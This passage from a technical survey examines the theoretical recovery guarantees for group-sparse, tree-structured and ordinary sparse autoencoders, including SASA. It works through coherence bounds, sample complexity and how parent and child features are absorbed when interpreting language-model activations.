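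The guarantee applies to hard selection, not to the tree norm. Baraniuk and colleagues' modified version of CoSaMP repeatedly estimates the code, keeps the best tree of $K$ nodes, and corrects the estimate using what remains unexplained. Jenatton and colleagues' paper on hierarchical sparse coding classes this as a nonconvex approach, separate from the convex norm. If the measurement matrix nearly preserves the lengths of sums of four tree-sparse signals, the final error is at most 15 times the length of the noise. When the signal only roughly fits the tree, the error bound also includes a multiple of the best tree-shaped code's approximation error. The result does not cover Tree SAE, because its encoder makes a single pass without correcting its estimate.

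### Does the method find the right groups?

A code can be close to the true one and still contain several weak false activations, so a small error does not ensure that the support is right. *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning* (Bach, 2007) gives a condition for finding the right groups as the amount of data grows without limit.

Let $D_J$ contain the atoms of the active groups, and let $u_J$ list the direction of each active group's code, scaled to length 1. With equal weights, the condition is that every inactive group $i$ satisfies

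$$\lVert D_i^\top D_J (D_J^\top D_J)^{-1} u_J \rVert_2 < 1$$

Shrinkage leaves a residual along the active groups, and the left-hand side measures how much of that residual group $i$ could explain. If it is below 1 for every inactive group, the group lasso finds the right groups with probability approaching 1. If it is above 1 for any inactive group, no penalty strength gives both the right groups and the right values in the limit. Bach notes that the strict inequality is both necessary and sufficient for single latents. For larger groups, recovery may succeed or fail when the left-hand side is exactly 1.

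The two-feature example shows what this means. Take the faithful atoms $p$ and $c$, and add the merged atom $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ in an inactive group of its own. On the input $p+c$:

- If $p$ and $c$ are in separate groups, $u_J = (1, 1)$ and the left-hand side is 1.41. The condition fails, and the penalty activates the merged atom.
- If $p$ and $c$ share a group, $u_J = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the left-hand side is exactly 1. This is the tie between the two codes that the group norm produced earlier.

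Bach's theorem does not formally cover this example because it assumes a fixed number of groups and an invertible covariance matrix. The second assumption rules out any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. The inequality still shows when a weak penalty would leave an extra atom unused.

Bach calls the result "rather disappointing" for practical group selection. When the covariance matrix is invertible, solving ordinary least squares and discarding the groups with small coefficients finds the right groups without any condition on correlations. Least squares has no unique solution when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so this method can't be used for an autoencoder. Giving inactive groups larger weights would satisfy the condition, but this requires first estimating which groups are inactive.

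Bach shows that a penalty that stays strong as the amount of data grows can sometimes find the correct groups even when the condition fails, but the values it estimates for those groups are still wrong.

### Overlapping groups

When groups overlap, the summed norm allows only certain supports, so it may be unable to return the true one. In their paper on structured variable selection, Jenatton and colleagues prove that the method can find the hull, the smallest allowed support that contains the true one. Their condition extends Bach's, and a version for many variables shows that the chance of finding the wrong hull falls exponentially with the number of observations. The constants depend on the groups, the smallest nonzero coefficient and how closely the true support fits its hull.

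Recovering the hull can guarantee a false positive. With the groups {capital, Paris} and {Paris, French}, the hull of "capital" and "French" also contains "Paris". A method that recovers the hull, as the theorem guarantees, will therefore also activate "Paris" on text about a French regional capital, unless {Paris} is also a group. Jenatton and colleagues acknowledge that the hull may be irrelevant when the groups are wrong, and leave learning the groups from data to future work.

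For the latent group lasso, Percival (2011), in *Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso*, bounds the error instead. With $M$ groups of at most $B$ variables and $n$ observations, the average squared prediction error is at most

$$\frac{64\sigma^2}{\kappa^2 n}\left(B + A\sqrt{B}\,\ln M\right)$$

where $A$ is a constant above 8 and $\kappa$ measures how far the predictors are from cancelling one another out. Adding groups raises $\ln M$, but the more serious cost is in $\kappa$. More overlap means more ways to divide a vector among the groups, and the condition has to hold for more of them. The value of $\kappa^2$ that Percival can guarantee is inversely proportional to $M$ times the largest number of groups that share a variable.

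This version of the bound is a poor fit for hierarchies. If ancestor groups make a child require its parents, a parent with 1,000 children is in at least 1,000 groups, so the bound is at least 1,000 times looser than for the same number of disjoint groups. The guaranteed value of $\kappa$ is also zero whenever there are more atoms than dimensions, so such a dictionary would need a separate argument. Percival advises against overly complex sets of groups because including every possible structure in the hope that one fits weakens the guarantee for all of them.

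Obozinski and colleagues note that Percival's results do not focus on whether the method finds the right support or groups. Percival does prove an asymptotic result for a reweighted version, but it assumes that the true support is exactly a union of groups and that the best way to divide the code among those groups is unique. Obozinski and colleagues set out to relax both assumptions.

### A test based on overlap between blocks

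Most of the conditions so far are impractical to check. Baraniuk and colleagues note that testing whether a given matrix preserves the lengths of all sparse codes is NP-complete. Coherence is easier to check because it only requires comparing every pair of blocks. In *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009) use coherence to guarantee exact recovery when there is no noise.

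Let each block have perpendicular unit atoms, and let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity between a vector in one block and a vector in another. Their condition for recovering any code with $s$ active blocks is then

$$s < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

Their paper divides the overlap by the block size, so its formula looks different but is equivalent. If the condition holds, two methods find the right code. One minimises the group norm among all codes that reproduce the input exactly. The other, block orthogonal matching pursuit, selects blocks one at a time and refits all the selected blocks after each choice. The Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents in the same way, but without the refitting.

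The condition can be derived from the first step of the second method. Suppose the strongest active block has a code of length $t$. When the method compares that block with the input, the other $s-1$ active blocks can reduce its score by at most $(s-1)\mu t$, so it scores at least $t - (s-1)\mu t$. An inactive block scores at most $s\mu t$. The method therefore always picks an active block in this step if $t - (s-1)\mu t > s\mu t$, which simplifies to $(2s-1)\mu < 1$, a rearrangement of the condition.

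For SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi assume that the model's true features satisfy this inequality. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, tests whether a dictionary of SASA's size could satisfy it with 20 active groups. It assumes 4,096 blocks of six perpendicular unit atoms in 768 dimensions.

1. Take the inner product of every atom with every atom, including itself, and add up the squares. The total is smallest when the atoms are spread evenly over all dimensions, and it is then $24{,}576^2/768 = 786{,}432$.
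2. Each block contributes 6 to this total through its own atoms, or 24,576 for all blocks. At least 761,856 must therefore come from pairs of different blocks.
3. There are $4{,}096 \times 4{,}095$ ordered pairs of blocks, so the average pair contributes at least 0.0454.
4. A pair's contribution is the sum of six squared overlaps, none larger than $\mu^2$. So $\mu^2$ is at least $0.0454/6 = 0.00757$, and $\mu$ is at least 0.087.
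5. The limit on $s$ is then at most $\tfrac12(1 + 1/0.087) = 6.2$.

Even the best possible arrangement of the blocks would therefore guarantee recovery of at most six active blocks, not 20. With the same blocks, the activations would need more than 6,656 dimensions before this guarantee could cover 20.

Smaller blocks do not solve the problem. For 4,096 one-dimensional blocks, $\mu$ is at least 0.033 and the condition covers at most 15 blocks. For all 24,576 atoms treated separately, it covers at most 14 atoms. Grouping raises the number of latents the condition could cover from 14 to 36 (six blocks of six), but SASA uses 120 latents.

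Eldar and colleagues construct a dictionary that achieves this kind of gain. It combines two sets of perpendicular blocks, with every block in one set overlapping equally with every block in the other. With blocks of six atoms in 768 dimensions, the dictionary has 256 blocks, and the block condition guarantees recovery for six active blocks, or 36 coefficients. For one version of this dictionary, the ordinary condition guarantees recovery for only six coefficients. Eldar and colleagues say that dictionaries with such large improvements seem hard to design, and that dividing random atoms into blocks will not generally produce one.

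The same averaging argument restricts when the assumption about true features can hold. If 20 one-dimensional features can be active at once in a 768-dimensional activation, the inequality can hold only if the model has at most 1,550 features in total. That is about twice the number of dimensions and implies much less superposition than a dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms would.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst possible combination of blocks, and the blocks in most combinations interfere with one another much less. A code with $s$ active blocks is unique if no nonzero code with up to $2s$ active blocks produces the zero vector. For six-dimensional blocks in general position, this holds for up to 64 active blocks in 768 dimensions. A noiseless activation therefore contains enough information to identify 20 active blocks, although finding them might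 require an impractical search. In simulations with random dictionaries, Eldar and colleagues found that the block methods recovered codes more often than the ordinary ones, even though such dictionaries do not generally have good coherence.

TopK faces a harder test than either of the methods in the theorem, because it scores all the blocks once and never corrects for the ones it has selected. Suppose that the encoder scores each block by its overlap with the input, as in the Grassmannian BSF. Every active block then has to beat every inactive one, including the weakest. If the weakest active block's code is a fraction $r$ as long as the strongest one's, the argument for matching pursuit gives

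$$s < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac r\mu\right)$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.087$, this covers only three blocks. SASA and the Vanilla BSF have separate encoder weights, which could learn to offset some of the overlap, but none of these theorems applies to such encoders.

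## Recovery guarantees when the dictionary must be learned

An autoencoder learns its atoms and codes together, which makes the problem non-convex. Suppose a dictionary has $p$ as its first atom and $c$ as its second. Swapping the two atoms and their latents gives an equally good dictionary. If the loss were convex, the average of these two dictionaries would be at least as good. But both atoms in the average are $(p+c)/2$, so no code can reconstruct $p$ from them.

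A learned dictionary can match the true one only up to changes that leave the fit unaffected, so identifiability has to allow for them:

- Single atoms are identifiable if every dictionary that explains the data equally well, under the same limits on sparsity, has the same atoms apart from their order and scale.
- Subspaces are identifiable if every such dictionary has the same subspaces apart from their order. The atoms inside a block may differ by any invertible change of basis, or by a rotation if they must be perpendicular unit vectors.

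Good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery of the true features. Tang and colleagues show that when there are more latents than features, many different sets of weights perfectly reconstruct every input that contains only one feature. In an example with four features, the reconstruction error was close to zero, but none of the learned encoder directions matched a true feature direction.

### What more data can guarantee

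*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) bounds the gap between a dictionary's average loss on $n$ training inputs and its expected loss on new ones. The bound holds for all dictionaries at once and shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. It covers the group norm explicitly, and also applies to the tree norm and both overlapping norms because its conditions on the penalty hold for any norm. For TopK, it requires an extra condition that stops active atoms from nearly cancelling one another.

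For a norm penalty, unit-length atoms and inputs no longer than $R$, the main term of the bound is

$$\frac{R^2}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\beta\ln n}{n}}$$

where $\beta$ is at least the number of entries in the dictionary. SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary has 18.9 million entries, and Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on 300 million tokens. A direct calculation for a norm penalty at that size gives at least $0.78R^2$. The loss, which counts half the squared error, can never exceed $0.5R^2$, because a code of all zeros is always available. The bound is therefore uninformative at this scale. Reducing it to a tenth of the possible range would take roughly 100 billion tokens.

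Even a tight bound on the loss would not bound the error in the atoms. In the two-feature example, the absorbed dictionary has the lower expected $\ell_1$ loss, so more data makes it more likely that this dictionary also has the lower training loss.

Related work, including *Sparse and spurious* (2014), examines whether the true dictionary is at least a local minimum under the $\ell_1$ penalty. Any guarantee that it is must restrict how features occur together, because by Dorrell's condition the true dictionary is not a local minimum when one feature occurs only with another.

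### Learning groups from a good start

Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021), in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, come closest to a guarantee for the group norm itself. Their encoder multiplies the input by the transposed dictionary and applies the group norm's shrinkage step once. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. They prove that gradient descent brings the atoms of each group close to the true ones if they start nearby.

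The first part of the proof shows that the encoder selects the right groups. Suppose that $\gamma$ groups are active and that their codes have lengths between $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$. Let $\delta$ be the distance between a group's learned and true atoms, and $\mu$ the largest cosine similarity between vectors in different true blocks. An active group scores at least $B_{\min}(1-\delta) - \gamma B_{\max}(\mu+\delta)$, while an inactive one scores at most $\gamma B_{\max}(\mu+\delta)$. A single threshold can separate them if

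$$2\gamma B_{\max}(\mu+\delta) \le B_{\min}(1-\delta)$$

The paper divides the overlap $\mu$ by the block size, but the undivided value is the safe choice. For a dictionary of SASA's size, where $\mu$ is at least 0.087, the condition holds for at most five active groups, even with perfect initialization and codes of equal length.

The second part shows that each step reduces the distance to the true atoms $A_g^*$:

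$$\lVert A_g^{\text{new}} - A_g^*\rVert^2 \le (1-\rho)\,\lVert A_g^{\text{old}} - A_g^*\rVert^2 + e$$

The squared distance shrinks geometrically to about $e/\rho$, so the learned atoms end up in a neighbourhood of the true ones but may not reach them. Rare concepts take longer to learn because the rate $\rho$ is proportional to how often the group occurs. The proof also assumes unlimited data, uncorrelated codes in different groups, and learned atoms that stay perpendicular within each group.

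The simulations started further from the true dictionary than the theory allows, with an average correlation of about 0.15 between initial and true atoms. Each of 10,000 inputs had 950 entries and combined three of 500 groups, with two atoms per group. Under the heaviest noise, the group autoencoder came closer to the true dictionary than an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and only the group autoencoder recovered the correct support. But 1,000 atoms in 950 dimensions overlap far less than the atoms in SASA's dictionary, which has 32 per dimension. The simulations also started from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, so they do not test a random start.

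Theodosis and colleagues trained ten groups of 16 atoms on images of handwritten digits, without using the labels. Using the group codes, a standard clustering method sorted test images by digit with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 54.1% using ordinary sparse codes and 54.5% using raw pixels. The number of groups matched the number of digits, which the researchers knew in advance, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

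### When are subspaces unique?

Independent subspace analysis looks for subspaces whose contributions are statistically independent. It can show that a decomposition is unique without using a sparsity penalty. A 2012 theorem by Gutch and Theis, as *Convolution Skew-$t$ Distributions* (2026) restates it, requires three things:

1. The contributions have finite variances and covariances.
2. No subspace has a Gaussian distribution.
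3. No linear change of coordinates splits a subspace into smaller independent parts.

The subspaces are then unique apart from their order and an invertible map inside each one. If the coordinates inside each block are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that map can only be a rotation. The second requirement is needed because a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction splits into independent parts along any pair of perpendicular axes. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves a similar result for complex-valued data.

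That version of the theorem assumes a square, invertible mixing matrix, so it does not cover a superposed dictionary, which has many more coordinates than observed dimensions. It supports treating a subspace as the unit to interpret, but it does not show that minimising a group norm will find that subspace.

### One concept on a sphere

For SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi prove a stronger result for a much simpler setting. Every input contains the same concept and nothing else, and the inputs lie uniformly on a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, where $d \ge 2$. Each block has at least $d$ atoms, and the gate keeps one block per input. The penalty is SASA's nuclear norm, not the group norm.

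If the penalty's coefficient $\lambda$ is positive and below $t^2/d$, every global minimum of the expected loss sends almost every input to the same block. That block spans exactly the concept's subspace, and every other block contributes nothing. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \left(1-\frac{\lambda d}{2t^2}\right)x$$

The direction is exact, and the length shrinks by less than half. The proof has four steps:

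1. A single block that produces this reconstruction has a loss of $d\lambda - d^2\lambda^2/(4t^2)$.
2. Averaged over the whole sphere, the squared component of an input along any direction in the subspace is $t^2/d$. A block that receives only some inputs can account for at most this amount in any direction.
3. This limits how much a block can contribute to the reconstruction for a given nuclear norm. Adding up the blocks and completing the square shows that no arrangement has a lower loss than the single block.
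4. If two blocks each receive a share of the inputs, each accounts for strictly less than $t^2/d$ in every direction. They then need more penalty for the same reconstruction, so the arrangement cannot be a minimum.

For a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.2$, one block has a loss of 0.36. If two blocks each take a pair of opposite quarters of the circle, their lowest possible loss is 0.53.

The limit on $\lambda$ is stricter for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in a fraction $f$ of inputs and all other inputs are zero, its average reconstruction error is multiplied by $f$, but the penalty on the weights stays the same. The limit is then $ft^2/d$, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits a common concept could suppress a rare one.

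### How many samples does the subspace need?

Dalili and Mahdavi also bound the number of samples needed to estimate the subspace from the leading eigenvectors of the samples' second-moment matrix. In a $D$-dimensional activation, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of every point on the sphere with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

$$n \ge 128\,d^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{2D}{\eta}\right)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

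For a two-dimensional concept in 768 dimensions, with a 10% error and 95% confidence, this gives about 529,000 samples. A six-dimensional concept requires about 4.8 million. These samples must contain only the concept.

The bound is very loose. The samples are noiseless and lie exactly in the subspace, so any two that are not parallel span a plane. Two random samples would almost surely be enough in the case where the formula gives 529,000. The theorem omits noise and the other concepts present, both of which would affect how many samples are needed in practice.

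They compare this figure with the number of samples that splitting needs. If $N$ atoms divide up a concept and only one fires at a time, splitting needs at least $(N-1)\ln(N(1-\eta)/\eta)$ samples for every atom to fire at least once with probability $1-\eta$. For the 16 atoms that cover a circle to within 10%, that is only 86 samples. The formulas therefore show no advantage for subspaces in this case, although the number of atoms, and so the number of samples, grows quickly in higher dimensions.

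### What the theorem about SASA leaves out

A trained dictionary has to handle several concepts at once. With only one concept, the encoder can send everything to one block without separating overlapping contributions. Dalili and Mahdavi note that extending the theorem to mixtures would require proving that SASA's one-pass encoder selects the right blocks. The coherence condition they cite guarantees correct selection for a slower method that is given the dictionary.

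The theorem also describes global minima but does not show that training reaches one. Tang and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it again with periodic resampling of dead latents after the first 5,000 steps. The second run ended with a lower loss, so the first had not reached a global minimum.

### Guarantees for ordinary autoencoders

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish learning the right atoms from producing the right codes. They study autoencoders with tied weights and no sparsity penalty and assume that features occur independently. When overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true atoms minimise the reconstruction error, but the codes can still be wrong.

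In one example, three features have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, so the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. In the code, the second feature appears weaker than the first, although it is the strongest, and the third disappears. A better encoder would not help, because an input with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produces the same activation.

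They prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, so that an input rarely contains more than one. For less sparse features, they give less weight in the loss to activation entries that mix more features. They report that this makes the latents more interpretable, but they give no comparable recovery theorem.

A different remedy, Group Bias Adaptation, gives groups of latents different target firing frequencies, which are meant to match how often features occur. It does not use a group norm. In a synthetic test with 128 features, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it recovered 100% of them when the targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they did not. Frequency targets would do little to prevent absorption by a rare child feature, because a "starts with S" latent that misses only "short" still fires almost as often as it should.

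Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a combination of at most $K$ features from a fixed list. They allow the best possible sparse code for each input and require that no small set of atoms nearly cancels out. By their uniqueness theorem, no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer atoms must use at least twice as many active latents on some inputs.

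Their main recovery theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active. If a dictionary with $m$ atoms has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are ordered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. A common feature is safe if the features left out are rare enough in total. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees on the order of $\sqrt m$ features. That is about 128 for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, before an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations and think the bound can be improved.

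They tested the theory on text embeddings from two large models. Each embedding summarises a whole passage in one vector. About 70% of the atoms in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 latents. The atoms were more stable than the theorem guarantees, but the comparison is between dictionaries of different sizes and does not show that the shared atoms are the model's own features.

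### If a child always implies its parent

Most of these theorems exclude strict hierarchies through their assumptions about which features occur together.

| Result | What it assumes about features | Strict parent and child allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Group-shrinkage autoencoder | Any two groups occur together about as often as by chance | No |
| Independent subspaces | Different subspaces are independent | Only inside one subspace |
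| SASA's single-block theorem | One concept fills a sphere evenly | No |
| Recovery under extreme sparsity | Features are independent and almost never coincide | No |
| Atomic features, uniqueness | Every combination of $K$ features occurs | No |
| Atomic features, main recovery theorem | Each feature sometimes occurs without any given other | No |
| Atomic features, hierarchical theorem | A parent occurs with one of its two children at a time | Yes |

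Independent subspace analysis can group a parent and its child in one subspace. If the possible codes are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, no change of axes makes the two coordinates independent, because independent coordinates would take at least four combinations of values. The method can therefore identify the subspace but not the parent's direction within it.

SASA's theorem does not apply to this pair, but SASA's loss can be calculated directly. Suppose that 80% of inputs are $p$ and 20% are $p+c$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one active block per input. The loss is 0.181 if both share a block and 0.191 if each has its own. The rank penalty slightly favours the shared block, provided that the block has enough atoms.

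The hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues is the only one in the table that allows a parent and child to be separate features. It guarantees that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as each parent and each child, but not that the atoms are correct. The following identity shows why:

$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + s z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - s\,p)$$

For any $s \ge 0$, both sides give the same activation and use the same number of latents, which fire on the same inputs. The child's atom can therefore include a negative multiple of the parent's atom, with the parent's latent too large whenever the child is present. Such a dictionary would detect both concepts correctly, but steering the model with the child's atom would also suppress the parent.

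A negative $s$ gives the absorbed dictionaries in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, with $\delta = -s$. The theorem excludes them because the child can be much stronger than the parent on some inputs, where the parent's latent would have to be negative. The guarantee therefore depends on the parent's and child's strengths varying enough, which they do not in the two-feature example.

Recovery also depends on allowing the right number of active latents. The theorem sets this to the number of true features per input, and its loss does not reward using fewer. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 latents with 32 active, the latent for words starting with "a" activated on at least 88% of the words in four subgroups. With 2,048 latents and 32 still active, the corresponding latent activated on only 24% of words starting with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as", and each of these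 subgroups had its own latent.

The parent's recovery improved again in the largest dictionaries, as the theory predicts, but those dictionaries had 128 active latents per input. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. In a real model, nobody knows how many features an input contains, so there is no direct way to set the limit that the theorem requires.
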